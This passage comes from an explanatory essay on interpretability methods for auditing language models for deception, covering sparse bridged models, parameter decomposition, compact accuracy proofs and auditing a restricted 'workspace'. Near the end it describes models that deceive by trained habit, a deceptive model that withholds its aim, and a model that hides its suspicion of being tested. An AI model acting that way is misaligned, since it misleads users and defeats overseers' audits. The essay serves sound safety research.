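For an existing dense model, they propose training a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to predict the other type. The translation worked less well in a second example.

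A weight-sparse model largely avoids the problem in the third premise, that something important may lie outside the list, because auditors examine the model itself and have no reconstruction error to explain. They can also count all its neurons and connections, which makes the second premise easier to meet. The fourth premise remains open because, in the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, and some nodes carried information in how strongly they fired. With a bridged model, auditors would also have to show that the translation missed nothing, which would reopen much of the third premise.

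### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* starts from an ordinary trained model and divides its weights into simple parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an early version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Singular value decomposition, an older technique, also splits a matrix into simple parts, but it cannot separate mechanisms in superposition and handles only one matrix at a time.

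The most developed version is in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire and others. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product uᵢvᵢᵀ is a *subcomponent*. Given an input *x*, it computes vᵢ · x, the amount of *x* that lies along vᵢ, and adds (vᵢ · x)uᵢ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training pushes Δ towards zero.

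A second network estimates, for every token, how necessary each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards low estimates, so that the model appears to use few subcomponents at a time. But subcomponents with an estimate of 0 must really be unnecessary, so during training the researchers scale them down by random amounts and also search for the combination of reductions that harms the model's predictions most. The predictions should stay about the same in every case. A further penalty discourages subcomponents from serving several functions.

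Requiring the model to work with any combination of the unnecessary parts removed is much stricter than requiring it to work with all of them removed at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the score for an answer and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the method has to count both as necessary.

The same requirement discourages feature splitting. Suppose a model handles all punctuation with one mechanism, and a decomposition replaces it with one copy for commas and another for full stops. On a comma, the full-stop copy is supposedly unnecessary, so the researchers are free to leave it fully on. Both copies then respond to the comma, and the output is twice as large as it should be. A sparse autoencoder can split the feature without this doubling because its entry for full stops stays off on a comma.

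According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition can recover the known mechanisms of toy models, including mechanisms in superposition and ones that use several dimensions. They then applied their version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever noticeably necessary, and an average of 205 were necessary per token.

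To test for splitting, they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas for transcoders trained on the same model it rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is the most direct evidence so far that a method can converge on a list of definite length. However, it comes from a small model, and a stable number does not show that each run found the same subcomponents.

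The method also covers attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents made the model attend to recent tokens. They acted across several attention heads, so someone studying one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism.

The subcomponents do not account for everything the model does. With Δ removed and every subcomponent on, the model performed as well as it had after 82% of its training compute. With only the necessary subcomponents on, it performed as well as it had after 8% to 12%. The subcomponents also met the stricter requirement only in part. When the researchers ran a 20-step search for a damaging combination of reductions, the model's predictions changed moderately. A 320-step search changed them beyond recognition, even though it reduced only supposedly unnecessary parts.

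No ordinary input turns weights down in this way, but the failure matters when auditors combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's answer to one prompt and a different set explains its answer to another, auditors can merge the explanations only if adding the second set does not change the first answer. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness this requires. They point out that demanding too much robustness would rule out good explanations, because the search can exploit random interference between parts that hardly matter.

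Labels are still a problem too. The automatic labels missed that two subcomponents tended to be active just after the first token of a text. Bushnaq and colleagues also stress that their graphs show how strongly one part influenced another, but not the computation that connects them. In one graph, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict a closing bracket when everything else was off. This small circuit failed completely when the researchers searched for damaging combinations, and the complete account was much larger.

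In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) demonstrated a related method on Qwen-3-8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as the Goodfire model. They decompose activations and weights together, and tie each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. They do this partly because the same weights can otherwise be decomposed in many ways, which is the doubt behind the first premise. Tying weights to activation features may make the method practical for large models, but it could also bring back some of the weaknesses of those features, such as feature splitting.

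Parameter decomposition helps most with the first premise, and the steady number of subcomponents gives some support to the second. For the third, the method puts whatever is missing into an explicit remainder, but the drop in performance shows that the necessary parts alone leave out a lot. The fourth and fifth are still open because people have to name the parts and work out what they do together.

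### Proofs instead of lists

Auditors could also try to prove guarantees about a model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how models work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They studied 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

One way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and a computer can check them all. The result is exact, but the method can't be used for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

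An explanation of the model can shorten the proof. If the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can bound the errors in attention and copying without running the model on every list. The guarantee is weaker because the proof has to assume the worst case wherever it skips a detail. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees. Proof length and the tightness of the guarantee therefore provide a way to measure understanding that doesn't depend on anyone finding a label convincing.

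The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 tiny effects, each of which moves a score up or down by 0.001. If their directions are random, they usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about their directions has to allow for a total as large as 10. If the right answer's score normally leads by 1, the model is nearly always correct, but the proof cannot show it. Large language models have far more such effects.

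A proof of this kind does not need a definite list of features or correct labels, and it assumes the worst about everything outside the explanation, so it does not rely on the first four premises. It still relies on the fifth, because someone has to state in mathematical terms what the model must not do. That is easy when the task is finding the largest number but much harder when the concern is deliberate deception. These proofs also bound only an average, which is not enough to judge whether a model is aligned.

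### A shorter list

If auditors can't list everything in a model, they could try to complete a shorter list. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception, refusals or the pursuit of goals. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on only part of its data. Either approach would save compute and might produce strong evidence about the situations it covered.

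A mathematician who read Gao's post asked whether a model might have a good explanation for each small region of its inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. In principle, separate explanations would be enough. If each one ruled out deception in its region, and the regions covered all possible inputs, the model would never deceive. But it is hard to show that the regions leave no gap, especially around situations nobody has thought of.

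Auditors could instead list only certain types of representation. A model can put some of its representations into words or use them to reason about a new problem. Others may serve only one narrow purpose, such as tracking whether a bracket is open. If representations of the first kind formed a shared workspace that many circuits could use, auditors looking for deliberate deception might need to list only the workspace's contents.

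A plausible argument for this is that, to deceive someone deliberately in an unfamiliar situation, a model has to keep track of what is true, what the other person believes, and which statement would mislead them. No narrow habit could have prepared it to combine these, so this information would probably have to be available for general reasoning. Researchers could then leave millions of representations for spelling, grammar and layout unexamined.

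The argument is weaker for deception that a model has practised. A model rewarded for misleading answers over thousands of training examples might produce them by habit, without representing the aim of misleading in a form it could report. Smith's sales assistant would be such a case, and a list of the workspace's contents would not reveal its deception.

Auditors would also need a way to tell what belongs on the list. They cannot rely on asking the model, because a deceptive model might be able to report its aim and choose not to. Claude Mythos Preview often showed internal signs of suspecting a test without saying so. Auditors could insert information into the activations and check whether the model can name it or reason with it, but this would show only that one representation belongs on the list, not that the list is complete.

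A shorter list would make the second premise easier to meet and leave fewer labels to check. The fifth premise would remain unsettled, because a model could still combine representations that are harmless on their own into a plan to mislead someone.
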